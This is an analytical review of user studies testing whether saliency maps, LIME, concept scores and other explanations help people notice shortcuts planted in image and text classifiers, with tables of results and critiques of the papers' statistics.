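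The method requires similarly aligned pictures, such as cropped faces or X-rays, and ranks each region over the whole dataset, so it can miss a shortcut that affects only some pictures. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, address the second problem by making the comparison for each picture and then grouping the results, much as SpRAy groups maps. They also masked the highlighted regions to test whether they affected predictions. But both versions need a label for the suspected attribute on every picture used to train the attribute predictor, so someone would have had to notice the horse tag before using either version to check for it.

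## Wolves in snow and hospital tags: can users spot a shortcut nobody told them about?

Developers can test whether a model relies on a watermark by removing it from the pictures, but they have no reason to run that test unless they suspect a problem. If they don't already suspect one, the saliency maps have to reveal it. Two well-known studies of models with planted shortcuts reached almost opposite conclusions about whether explanations help people notice them. In 2016, nearly every student who saw LIME's explanations worked out that a classifier was using snow to recognise wolves. In 2022, a study of 200 people concluded that no type of explanation led participants to reject a flawed model unless the researchers had warned them about shortcuts, and even then only one type did.

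### Wolves in snow

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately built a bad classifier. They picked 20 training photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, and trained a simple linear model on features from an existing image network. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the image, whatever the animal looked like.

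The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken a graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten predictions without explanations. Eight were right, but the classifier mistook a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told wolves from huskies. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered again. Three evaluators read the answers and decided whether each student had mentioned snow or the background.

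| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The students were right to lose trust, because the classifier did use snow. After seeing the explanations, 25 of the 27 students named snow and 3 trusted the classifier, so at least one did both. But before they saw any explanation, 17 students already distrusted it and 12 had named snow. The rule was fairly easy to guess from the photographs, because five of the ten contained snow and the classifier predicted "wolf" for exactly those five.

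The students might also have done better the second time just because they looked at the pictures again. The experiment can't rule this out because no group looked twice without explanations. It also can't show whether LIME would have made students distrust a good classifier, because nobody was asked to judge one.

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) addressed the first of these problems in a larger version of the test, with 242 people recruited online. Each person saw one of six kinds of saliency map, a sham map that marked eye-catching parts of the picture without using the model, or no map. Participants studied five photographs with the classifier's predictions, then predicted its answers for seven new photographs without maps, and did this three times. Half of the predictions they studied were wrong, so being able to tell wolves from huskies didn't help them predict the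 classifier's answers.

In the last round, people who had seen no maps predicted 63% of the answers correctly, and those who had seen sham maps predicted 61%. The figure was 84% with Grad-CAM and 78% with either SmoothGrad or occlusion. SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of several noisy copies of a picture, while occlusion covers parts of the picture and measures how the output changes. Across the three rounds, only Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad and occlusion were significantly better than no map. Real maps therefore helped people learn the snow rule, and not merely by making them pay more attention.

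Snow may be an unusually easy case, though. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* also used photographs of two kinds of fox that a standard network often confused, and none of the six methods helped with those. The experiment measured how well people understood the classifiers, not whether they trusted them.

### Choosing the better of two classifiers

In a companion test, Ribeiro and colleagues compared two classifiers trained on the newsgroup posts about Christianity and atheism. One learnt from the original posts, and the other from a version with many of the words that wouldn't generalise removed. The original classifier got 94% of the held-back posts right and the cleaned one 88.6%, so anyone going by the test score would have chosen the original. On 1,638 web pages about the same subjects, the original got 57.3% right and the cleaned one 69.0%.

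The participants, recruited online, knew something about religion but weren't machine-learning experts. They saw explanations for both classifiers side by side, with at most six words for each of six posts, and chose the classifier they thought would do better in the real world. The explanations came either from LIME or from a simpler method that removed the most influential words one by one. The researchers selected the posts either at random or with a procedure called submodular pick. Each of the four combinations of explanation and selection method had 100 participants.

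Submodular pick tries to cover the words that matter in many explanations without repeating itself. If W_ij is the weight of word j in the explanation of post i, the importance of the word is

I_j = √(Σ_i |W_ij|).

The value of a set of posts is the total importance of the words that appear in at least one of their explanations. The procedure starts with an empty set and keeps adding the post that raises this value most. Suppose one word has a weight of 1 in nine explanations and another has a weight of 1 in four. Their importances are the square roots of their total weights, 3 and 2. Once the set contains a post with the first word, a second such post adds nothing for that word, but a post with the other word adds 2. The final set's value is guaranteed to be at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the highest value possible for a set of that size.

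Participants were good at finding the better classifier in all four versions. They did much better with posts chosen by submodular pick than with random ones, and better with LIME than with the simpler method. A shortcut that affects many predictions gets a high importance score, so submodular pick is likely to show it early.

Ribeiro and colleagues then asked people to delete words they thought the worse classifier shouldn't use. After three rounds, which took under 11 minutes in total, the retrained classifiers did much better on the web pages, although the participants didn't know those pages existed. Participants deleted an average of 200 words when they saw selected posts and 157 when they saw random ones.

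These two tests are better evidence than the wolf experiment that people can find a shortcut without a warning, since nobody pointed out the suspicious words. But choosing between two classifiers is easier than deciding whether to approve one. A list that includes "Posting" and "Host" looks bad beside a list of religious terms, but a person who sees only the first list has to decide for herself what a good list would contain. Everyone in the comparison also saw explanations, so the test doesn't show how people would have chosen without them. Ribeiro and colleagues do cite an earlier study in which people failed to notice the problem in the newsgroup data even after reading many of a classifier's mistakes.

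Submodular pick also requires features that recur across inputs, as words do but patches of a photograph don't. Ribeiro and colleagues left the selection of images to later work.

### Dogs on planted backgrounds

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) tested separately whether saliency maps highlight a shortcut and whether people act on it. The wolf experiment had not separated the two. To test the maps, they trained a network on birds pasted onto sky and dogs pasted onto a bamboo forest. When shown only the backgrounds, the network classified 97% of them correctly, so it had learnt the shortcut. They then compared the maps from 15 saliency methods with the same methods' maps for the background alone. The similarity ranged from 0.78 to 0.98, where 1 means identical.

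In the second study, 54 people from a university mailing list played quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. More than 80% reported some machine learning experience. Participants saw photographs of dogs with the predicted breed and a saliency map, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether the model was ready for sale. One model was normal. Another was trained on photographs in which each breed had its own background, such as snow for the Great Pyrenees and sand dunes for the Newfoundland. Three more had other faults, such as being trained on random labels.

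| Saliency method | Normal model: median (mean) | Shortcut model: median (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla gradients | 4 (3.88) | 2 (2.35) |
| SmoothGrad | 4 (3.77) | 2 (1.98) |
| Integrated gradients | 3 (2.81) | 3 (3.05) |

Integrated gradients produces a saliency map by adding up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the photograph. When shown these maps, participants rated the shortcut model slightly higher than the normal one.

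Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people failed to identify defective models from the maps and relied mainly on the predicted breeds. That fits the results for the three other faulty models, which gave visibly wrong answers, but it understates how well people did with the shortcut model. The researchers tested that model on the same backgrounds it had learnt from, so its predictions should have revealed little about the fault. Yet its mean rating fell by more than 1.5 points with two of the three methods. For every method, most participants also explained their rating by saying that the map didn't highlight the part of the image they expected.

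Some participants still recommended the shortcut model, and participants overall rejected it less firmly than the other faulty models. Every group saw maps, so part of the drop might have come from how odd the dogs looked in pasted scenery. Adebayo and colleagues note that most people can check a dog's breed, and that users might rely more on the maps in a less familiar task.

### A hospital tag on X-rays of hands

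Participants in the 2020 study saw only pictures that contained the shortcut. In practice, a reviewer may not know which pictures to look at. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) imagine an engineer who receives a model that detects arthritis in knee X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag.

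To study this situation, they planted three signals in training images: a text tag reading "MGH", a striped pattern and a blurred background. Each signal appeared with only one class. In one dataset, for example, models had to sort hand X-rays into five age groups, and the tag appeared only on X-rays of children before puberty. The other datasets were knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

They measured how strongly a model relied on a signal with a spurious score. If f(x) is the class the model predicts for an image x without the signal, x + c is the same image with the signal added, and j is the class that the signal accompanied in training, the score is

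SC = P( f(x + c) = j | f(x) ≠ j ).

Suppose a model assigns 100 untagged X-rays to the four age groups other than "pre-puberty". If adding the tag changes 90 of these predictions to "pre-puberty", the score is 0.90. Adebayo and colleagues called a model "spurious" if it scored above 0.85 for any of the signals, and "normal" if it scored below 0.1 for every signal and every class. They left out models that fit neither definition, so their results describe strong reliance on a signal, which should be the easiest kind to see in saliency maps.

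They then compared maps using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which measures how alike two images look. They treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. The four measures are:

- The **known-signal measure** (K-SSD) compares the spurious model's map of a tagged image with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. A high value is good.
- The **cause-for-concern measure** (CCM) compares the two models' maps of an untagged image. A high value is bad, because someone who saw only such images would have no sign that anything was wrong.
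- The **false-alarm measure** (FAM) compares the two models' maps of a tagged image. A high value is bad, because the normal model then looks as if it used the tag too.
- A variant of the false-alarm measure (FAM-GT) compares the normal model's map of a tagged image with the ideal map. A high value is again bad.

For the tag on X-rays of hands, the values were as follows.

| Measure | Vanilla gradients | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
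|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-SSD | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| CCM | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| FAM | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| FAM-GT | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

The maps highlighted the tag when the model used it (first row), but the normal model's maps also looked a good deal like a picture of the tag alone (last row). The two rows differ by only 0.09 for vanilla gradients and 0.21 for integrated gradients. In the dog photographs, vanilla gradients gave the normal model a higher score (0.76) than the spurious one (0.71). Clark and colleagues' watermark experiment in 2026 found the same kind of false alarm.

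The CCM values are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues take them to show that the maps don't reveal an unknown signal. Yet three of the four values are below 0.4, which on their own scale means the two models' maps looked rather different. The comparison also lacks a baseline for how much the maps of two normal models differ. Still, the practical conclusion is probably right, because a real engineer has one model and nothing to compare it with, and no map of an untagged X-ray can highlight a tag that isn't there.

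In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, researchers put a red patch on training pictures of sheep, and the resulting model mistook a sheep without the patch for a cow. A Grad-CAM map of that picture couldn't show why. The cause became visible only when they looked for the training images that had most influenced the prediction, which were sheep with the patch.

The saliency maps failed to reveal the blurred background even when the researchers knew where to look. On the hand X-rays, K-SSD was between 0.13 and 0.21. A blur covers a large area and has no outline, so it is much less obvious than a tag.

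### Concept scores and influential training images

The 2022 paper also tested two kinds of explanation that aren't saliency maps. The first, TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), measures how much a class depends on a concept that the user chooses. The user collects images that contain the concept, such as X-rays with a hospital tag, and other images that don't. Inside the network, each image becomes a long list of numbers, and a linear classifier finds the direction v that best separates the two sets. The sensitivity of class k to the concept, for an image with internal values a, is

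S = ∇h_k(a) · v,

where h_k is the network's score for the class. It is positive if moving the internal values a little towards "tag" would raise the score. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which this is so.

When the researchers tested for the tag, the stripe and the blur, TCAV detected all but the blur, and it raised fewer false alarms than the saliency maps. When they tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, the scores for the spurious and normal models were too similar to tell apart. So TCAV can confirm a suspected shortcut, such as the hospital tag, but only if the user thinks to test for it.

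The second method ranks the training images by how much each one affects the model's error on a given test image. When a spurious model was tested on a tagged X-ray, tagged training images ranked higher. But a common check on such rankings is the share of top images that belong to the same class as the test image. That share was also higher for the spurious model, so a user who relied on it would have trusted the worse model more.

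### What 200 people recommended

For the user study, Adebayo and colleagues recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. They randomly divided the participants into two groups and told only one about possible spurious signals. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, influential training images or no explanation, and rated dog-breed models on the same 1-to-5 scale as in 2020. The no-explanation condition served as a control, which the 2020 study lacked. The table gives the median ratings.

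| Explanation | Normal model, not warned | Spurious model, not warned | Normal model, warned | Spurious model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations led participants to reject the spurious model unless they had been warned, and then only TCAV did.

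This conclusion depends on what counts as success. If an explanation is meant to keep a bad model from being sold, SmoothGrad failed, because a median of 3 is only the middle of the scale and a company might well sell a model with such ratings. The result is more favourable if the maps only need to move trust in the right direction. Unwarned participants with SmoothGrad gave the spurious model 3 and the normal model 4, while those without explanations gave both models 4. Participants with SmoothGrad therefore trusted the worse model less, as justified trust requires, but not by enough to settle whether it should be sold.

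The warning didn't change the SmoothGrad medians. It lowered TCAV users' ratings by one point for each model, so the gap between the two models stayed the same. The rating of 2 may therefore reflect general suspicion as much as a better ability to recognise the flaw. A warning that makes reviewers more suspicious in general will also lead them to reject some sound models. Medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to show which explanation is right, and a median of 3 could equally describe a group of undecided people or one split between approval and rejection.

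Participants who were warned that a model might rely on a shortcut, but were given no explanations, scored the normal model 3 and the spurious model 4. They saw only predictions, so they had no way to find out which model relied on a shortcut.

### Why the students found the snow

The results from 2016 and 2022 conflict less than the papers' conclusions suggest, because the wolf experiment used a shortcut that was easy to find. Snow is visible, has an everyday name and fills a recognisable part of the picture. The hospital tag is just as visible, but the blur isn't, and Adebayo and colleagues got by far their worst results with the blur.

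The choice of examples mattered too. Half of the wolf and husky pictures contained snow, and the model's two mistakes were the ones that would reveal that it relied on the snow. A reviewer who picks ten X-rays from a hospital archive may not see any tags. According to Adebayo and colleagues, a saliency map can confirm that a model uses a visible signal only if the input contains the signal and the map explains the class that the signal accompanies. Both conditions held for the photographs of animals in snow only because Ribeiro and colleagues knew what the students were supposed to find.

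Ribeiro and colleagues also chose students who understood spurious correlations and asked them directly how the classifier told the animals apart. Nearly half mentioned snow before they saw an explanation, so the maps mostly had to confirm one of several guesses. In the 2022 study, a quarter of the participants had no familiarity with machine learning, and participants were asked whether they would recommend the model. Someone can name a shortcut and still recommend the model, as at least one of the students in effect did.

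The newsgroup test is the hardest to reconcile with the later pessimism, because its participants had no training and no warning. However, they saw words instead of heatmaps, had a second classifier for comparison and, in the most successful version, saw examples that a program had picked to cover the features each classifier used. A tool could give reviewers all three aids, but nobody can ensure that they will suspect the right shortcut in advance.

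### A program that reads the maps

If people can't find an unknown shortcut in the maps, either the maps don't contain the evidence or people can't see it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues, 2022) tried to tell which by replacing the human viewer with a program.

They objected first to Adebayo and colleagues' measures, which use different units for saliency maps, concepts and training images, and have no clear zero. To demonstrate the problem, they created one set of "ideal" heatmaps that highlighted a planted stripe whenever they should, and another set of pure noise. The ideal heatmaps scored 1.000 on K-SSD and 0.991 on CCM, while the noise scored 0.965 and 0.996. These scores were too close to reveal that one set was perfect and the other useless.

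Their alternative is to train a classifier that looks at an explanation and decides whether it came from a spurious model or a normal one. In theory, the classifier's average error is related to how different the two sets of explanations are. If P is the distribution of explanations from spurious models and Q the distribution from normal ones, a perfectly trained classifier has a loss of

ℓ = 1 − D_JS(P, Q),

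where D_JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measured in bits. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. Real classifiers were rarely good enough for this formula to hold, so Cardozo and colleagues define the Explainer Divergence Score simply as the share of explanations that the classifier gets right. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. On this measure, the ideal heatmaps scored 0.82 and the noise 0.51.

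For the main experiment, they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal networks for each type of planted mark, using simple computer-generated pictures of shapes. They trained the classifier on the explanations from 70 networks of each kind and tested it on those from the other 30 of each. The table gives the scores for saliency maps made with integrated gradients. The "hardest pictures" didn't contain the mark and belonged to a class it had never appeared with.

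| Planted mark | Flat shapes: all pictures | Flat shapes: hardest pictures | 3D shapes: all pictures | 3D shapes: hardest pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small square | 0.80 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Vertical stripe | 0.83 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Noise over the whole picture | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

Influential training images did slightly better than saliency maps on the flat shapes and much worse on the 3D ones, while concept-based explanations usually came last. Most surprisingly, the program still recognised almost every spurious network on the hardest pictures of 3D shapes, where the saliency maps showed no sign of a shortcut that would be obvious to a human viewer.

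The maps can therefore contain evidence that people miss, and Adebayo and colleagues' results partly reflect the limits of human eyesight. But this is little help to the engineer with the knee X-rays, because the program was trained on maps from 70 networks with the shortcut it had to detect and 70 without it. That gave it far more information about the shortcut than any warned participant received. Cardozo and colleagues call the shortcut unknown because it need not appear in the picture, but whoever trains the program has to know about it. The program may also have detected some other by-product of how the spurious networks learnt, since its success on unrelated classes has no clear explanation. Testing the program on a kind of shortcut absent from its training would show whether the approach can find new ones.

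### Studies from 2023 to 2026

No published study seems to have repeated the 2022 user study, and newer work addresses the question only indirectly. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) asked participants to find and remove shortcuts from image classifiers that use recognisable concepts. The instructions explained what a shortcut was, with wolves in snow as the example, so these participants, like the warned group, knew to look for shortcuts.

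*Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) tested whether people notice that a model is biased when graphics spell out the size and direction of each feature's effect. These graphics improved understanding by 0.68 standard deviations compared with less explicit ones, but raised perceived bias by only 0.22 and lowered trust by only 0.26. Asking people about bias may have prompted them to look for it.

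Automatic searches haven't removed the need for a person to suspect a shortcut either. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* used SpRAy, a method that groups saliency maps, to label which pictures contained a shortcut. SpRAy worked poorly when the shortcut was a complex feature, or when very few pictures broke the link between the shortcut and the class.

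The largest relevant experiment is a randomised trial by Jabbour and colleagues, described in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure. According to The Hospitalist, 226 of them saw a model's predictions with heatmaps and 231 saw the predictions alone. When the model was reasonably accurate, the predictions raised the clinicians' own accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and 4.4 points with them, the University of Michigan reports. Their accuracy fell seriously when they used models that had been biased on purpose. The heatmaps for these models highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, but didn't help the clinicians regain the lost accuracy. The trial measured reliance on single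 predictions, so it doesn't show whether the same clinicians would have advised a hospital against buying the biased models.

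## Doctors and students judge models by constructed heatmaps

When a heatmap highlights the wrong part of an image, either the model or the saliency method may be at fault, and researchers often can't tell which. Han and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing the models and drawing the heatmaps. They gave participants a score for how faithful each map was. They could then vary alignment and faithfulness separately and see which one participants relied on when deciding whether to recommend a model.

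### Turning students and doctors into experts

The participants were 22 computer science students and 22 doctors. They had to tell male monarch butterflies from females, monarchs from viceroys (a similar species), and pneumonia from a collapsed lung on chest X-rays.

Male monarchs have thin veins and black spots on their hindwings, while females have thick veins and no spots. Viceroys have a line across their hindwings that monarchs lack. Few people know these differences, but they are quick to learn, so Han and colleagues could decide who would be an expert in each butterfly task by teaching only some participants. They didn't teach anyone to read X-rays, because the doctors had learnt this in medical school.

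| Task | Students | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Male or female monarch | experts (taught) | laypeople |
| Monarch or viceroy | experts (taught) | experts (taught) |
| Pneumonia or collapsed lung | laypeople | experts (medical training) |

This design separates knowledge from profession. If doctors simply think about heatmaps differently from computer scientists, they should do so in all three tasks.

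Participants imagined that a company or regulator had hired them to assess models. Each task had four images, one for each combination of aligned or unaligned and faithful or unfaithful heatmaps. Participants classified each image themselves, then saw its heatmap and the heatmap's faithfulness score and rated the model from +2 (recommend) to −2 (reject). The researchers told them that each image involved a different model and that every model was 97% accurate.

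The faithfulness score, called the F-score, suits methods like LIME, which approximate a model f near one input with a simpler model g. It is the share of altered inputs x₁, …, xₙ on which the two models nearly agree:

F = (number of inputs with |f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ)| < δ) / n,

where δ is the largest difference that the user is willing to ignore. In this experiment the researchers made the scores up, choosing extreme values such as 0.05 and 0.95.

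### Experts followed alignment

The table shows how much average trust rose when the map was aligned instead of unaligned, and when it was faithful instead of unfaithful. Asterisks mark statistically significant differences.

| Participants and task | Effect of alignment, faithful maps | Effect of alignment, unfaithful maps | Effect of faithfulness, aligned maps | Effect of faithfulness, unaligned maps |
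|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students as experts, monarch sexes | 1.50* | 1.05* | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Doctors as experts, X-rays | 1.81* | 1.11* | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| Doctors as laypeople, monarch sexes | −0.10 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.80* |
| Students as laypeople, X-rays | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.09 |

Students trusted a model more when its heatmap was aligned for the butterflies they had learnt about, but not for the X-rays. Doctors did so for the X-rays but not for the butterflies. When both groups learnt to recognise viceroys, alignment raised trust in both, by between 0.95 and 1.63 points. Knowledge of the task therefore mattered more than profession. One doctor wrote that what counted was "whether the model looked at the relevant anatomy".

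The evidence about laypeople is much weaker. Han and colleagues conclude that laypeople base their trust on faithfulness, but only one of the four relevant differences was significant, and neither of the two for X-rays was. The written comments support the conclusion somewhat better. One student relied on the F-score for the X-rays because "I didn't know whether what it highlighted was correct".

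It is also unclear who counted as a layperson. The paper describes keeping only people who misclassified all four images, but the printed averages fit groups of 20 doctors and all 22 students. Someone guessing between two answers would have only a 1 in 16 chance of getting all four wrong. Perhaps "don't know" counted as wrong, or the researchers removed only people who got every image right.

### A misprinted threshold

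The researchers ran 36 statistical tests, so they divided the usual threshold of 0.05 by 36 to reduce the risk of a chance finding. That gives about 0.0014, but the paper prints 0.0001, probably by mistake, since the asterisks in its tables match 0.0014.

At a threshold of 0.0001, the only significant result for laypeople (p = 0.00077) would no longer be significant. Nor would three of the eight results showing that experts followed alignment (p-values between 0.00024 and 0.00029). All three come from unfaithful maps, where following alignment is a mistake. At the correct threshold, all eight results are significant.

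The doctors' X-ray results may contain another error. The test statistics for alignment, 5.78 and 4.5, match those for one of the expert groups in the viceroy task, although the average differences don't. The doctors' differences are large enough that the conclusion probably holds, but the exact p-values are doubtful.

### What a careful judge would do

An expert who knows whether a map is faithful should treat the four combinations as follows.

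| Map | What it suggests about the model | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful and aligned | It used the relevant part of the image | Trust the model more |
| Faithful and unaligned | It used something else | Trust it less and find out what it used |
| Unfaithful and aligned | Very little | Ignore the map and rely on other evidence |
| Unfaithful and unaligned | Very little | Ignore the map and rely on other evidence |

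A careful expert would therefore give both models with unfaithful maps the same rating, based on their 97% accuracy. But the experts rated the model with the sensible-looking map about one point higher on a scale that spans four points. They also rejected a model with an unaligned map about equally firmly whether the map was faithful or not, although only the faithful map was good evidence against the model.

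The experts took some account of the score. Alignment affected the doctors' trust 39% less when the X-ray maps were unfaithful than when they were faithful, and the students' trust 30% less in the monarch task. The experts were right to rely less on alignment when maps were unfaithful, but with scores near 0.05, they should have reduced that reliance much more.

Han and colleagues describe laypeople's attention to faithfulness as correct. It is a sensible first check, but a high F-score shows only that the explanation describes the model accurately, and an accurate explanation can show that a model is bad. The doctors who hadn't learnt about monarchs trusted a model 0.80 points more when its unaligned map was faithful, whereas an expert would have had reason to reject the model because of that map. A careful layperson would have relied on the model's stated accuracy and asked someone else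 whether the highlighted region made sense. Still, a regulator might reasonably share the laypeople's preference for faithful explanations, since they let other people check how the model works.

The experiment has other limits. Each combination appeared on only one image per task, so something about that image or drawing might have affected the ratings. Because the models were imaginary, the researchers couldn't check whether people's trust matched a model's performance.

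### Ranking images by alignment

The experts' mistake is a particular risk with tools such as Shared Interest, because sorting images by overlap emphasises alignment, which experts already rely on too much. The dermatologist who discarded the melanoma classifier after seeing many unaligned maps had no measure of how faithful the maps were.

Suppose a model uses a shortcut on 50 of 1,000 images and the maps correctly show this. On the other 950 images the model uses the right region, but the saliency method puts the evidence in the wrong place 30% of the time. An analyst who looks at the images with low overlap will find 50 real shortcuts and 285 false alarms, so about 85% of the apparent faults come from the saliency method.

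Printing a faithfulness score beside each map may not be enough, because the doctors saw such scores and still followed the unfaithful maps. A safer tool might remove maps that fail a faithfulness test, sort the rest, and report how many it removed. It would still need a suitable test, and existing tests can give conflicting results.

### Misplaced heatmaps on chest X-rays

Saliency methods often highlight the wrong part of a medical image. Pranav Rajpurkar, Matthew Lungren and Adriel Saporta led a study of seven such methods, described in Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*. The study covered ten findings on chest X-rays, such as fluid around the lungs and an enlarged heart. Its dataset of outlines is called CheXlocalize.

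Two radiologists drew reference outlines of each finding, and three others marked the same X-rays independently to show how closely human experts agree. Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven saliency methods, but its overlap with the reference outlines was on average 24% lower than that of the three radiologists. Its brightest point was also 29% less likely to fall inside the outline than the point they chose. For two of the ten findings, however, Grad-CAM overlapped the reference outlines better than the radiologists did.

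The model was excellent at detecting medical devices, such as pacemakers and tubes, with an AUC of 0.97. Yet the brightest point of its heatmap fell on the device only about 36% of the time, compared with more than 90% for the radiologists' point. A reviewer who judged the model by its heatmaps might have rejected it for a task it did well.

These figures don't prove that the model used the right evidence, since it might have inferred that a device was present from other signs of serious illness. But Grad-CAM's low resolution could also explain the misplaced maps. It calculated importance on a grid of 14 by 14 cells and stretched the result over an X-ray about 2,000 pixels wide. Each cell therefore covered roughly 140 pixels in each direction, which is too coarse to trace a thin tube or a small lesion.

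The maps did worst on findings that were small or had complicated shapes. A tool that ranked these X-rays by overlap would therefore put many such findings among the worst matches, even if the model had detected them for good reasons. Comparing overlap only among findings of similar size would reduce this problem.

### Tidier maps from less accurate models

A heatmap's appearance can also affect trust. In an experiment in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026), 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision rated maps from three kinds of model. Each student saw 60 vanilla gradient maps, one from each kind of model for each of 20 small pictures, ten of clothing and ten of animals and vehicles. The students didn't know which model had produced which map.

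One kind of model had ordinary training. The second had adversarial training, meaning it was trained on pictures with small alterations chosen to make it fail. The third combined adversarial training with a filter that blurs the network's intermediate calculations. The students rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that the explanation made them trust the model's classification.

| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with smoothing |
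|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust rating | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| Accuracy on clothing | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| Accuracy on animals and vehicles | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| Accuracy on clothing altered to fool the model | 9.5% | 67.7% | 66.8% |
| Accuracy on animals and vehicles altered to fool the model | 4.8% | 54.3% | 53.9% |

The students gave the lowest ratings to maps from the models that were most accurate on unaltered pictures. They described these maps as too noisy and praised the smoothed ones for matching the object better. Scores on a pixel-removal test of faithfulness differed little between the three kinds of model, so faithfulness doesn't explain the preference.

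Bhusal and colleagues use a very simple network to explain how training can change a map. If the network's output is f(x) = H(w·x), where w is a list of weights and H is a smooth function, the gradient map is φ(x) = H′(w·x)w. For a slightly altered picture x′,

‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖ ≤ max|H″| · ‖w‖² · ‖x′ − x‖.

H″ measures how sharply the function bends. When the function bends less, a small change to the picture can change the map only slightly. The saliency method stays the same, so a steadier map can be a by-product of training rather than a sign that the model's answers are better founded.

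The students' preference could have been right for some uses. The adversarially trained models resisted deliberate tampering much better, so a developer worried about attacks might choose one despite its lower accuracy on ordinary pictures. But the students were judging single classifications and saw no evidence about tampering. If they had chosen a model for ordinary use based on its maps, they would have lost about ten percentage points of accuracy.

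### Heatmaps compared with bar charts

Saliency explanations don't always increase trust. In *Perceived System Predictability*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) asked 200 online workers to learn how a program classified restaurant reviews as positive or negative. The program added up a fixed score for each word, so each word's importance was known exactly and the explanations were faithful.

The researchers divided 150 participants equally among six versions, which showed heatmaps over the words, bar charts of the same importance values or no explanation, each with or without a box where people could try their own sentences. Another 50 people saw no explanations and used versions of the program that added random noise to the word scores. Everyone studied 20 examples, half of which the program had got wrong, and then predicted its answers for new sentences. Finally, they rated how much they trusted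 the program and how predictable it seemed.

Heatmaps were associated with lower trust than bar charts (p = 0.005) or no explanation (p = 0.004). But people shown heatmaps found the program more predictable than those shown bar charts did (p = 0.010). The type of explanation had no significant effect on how well people actually predicted the program's answers. Random noise made people's predictions worse without making the program seem less predictable.

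The lower trust was probably a good thing, because the program was poor. For example, it classified "Not bad!" as negative, and a heatmap can expose this kind of fault by highlighting "bad". Participants who trusted the program more also tended to predict its answers less accurately. But the heatmaps didn't improve people's predictions, so it isn't clear that they lowered trust by helping people understand the program's faults.

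The results for trust and predictability may also reflect a single effect. Schuff and colleagues adjusted for perceived predictability when they compared trust, and for trust when they compared perceived predictability. Because the two ratings were positively correlated (0.56), this adjustment could make heatmaps appear to raise perceived predictability even if they lowered only trust. The effects also depended on whether people had tried their own sentences. Among those who had, heatmaps no longer made the program seem more predictable than bar charts did.

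### Trust junk

Extra information can raise trust even when it doesn't help people judge the model. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) tested this in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, using a model that predicted whether law graduates would pass the bar exam. It predicted that every Black man would fail and everyone else would pass. The model was 93.7% accurate because most graduates in the data had passed, but predicting a pass for everyone would have been 94.8% accurate.

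The researchers use "trust junk" for material that encourages trust without helping anyone assess the model. They randomly assigned 83 people to one of three versions of an explanation. The basic version showed a candidate's profile, the prediction and a note that computer scientists at a prestigious university had built the model. The second version added accuracy statistics. The full version also had charts comparing the candidate with others and short profiles of three similar candidates. All the information was correct. Each participant reviewed eight candidates, predicted whether each would pass and then answered questions about the model.

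| | Full version | Other versions |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model | 82.6% | 69.5% |
| Followed the model when it was wrong | 89.3% | 75.3% |
| Trust score | 25.3 | 16.8 (basic), 20.1 (with accuracy statistics) |

The differences in agreement and errors were significant, as was the difference in trust between the full and basic versions. People who saw the basic version also rated the model less fair across race, at 3.9 out of 7, compared with 4.8 for each of the more detailed versions. Twelve of the 28 people with the basic version mentioned possible unfairness over race or gender, more than in either of the other groups. Nobody worked out the model's rule.

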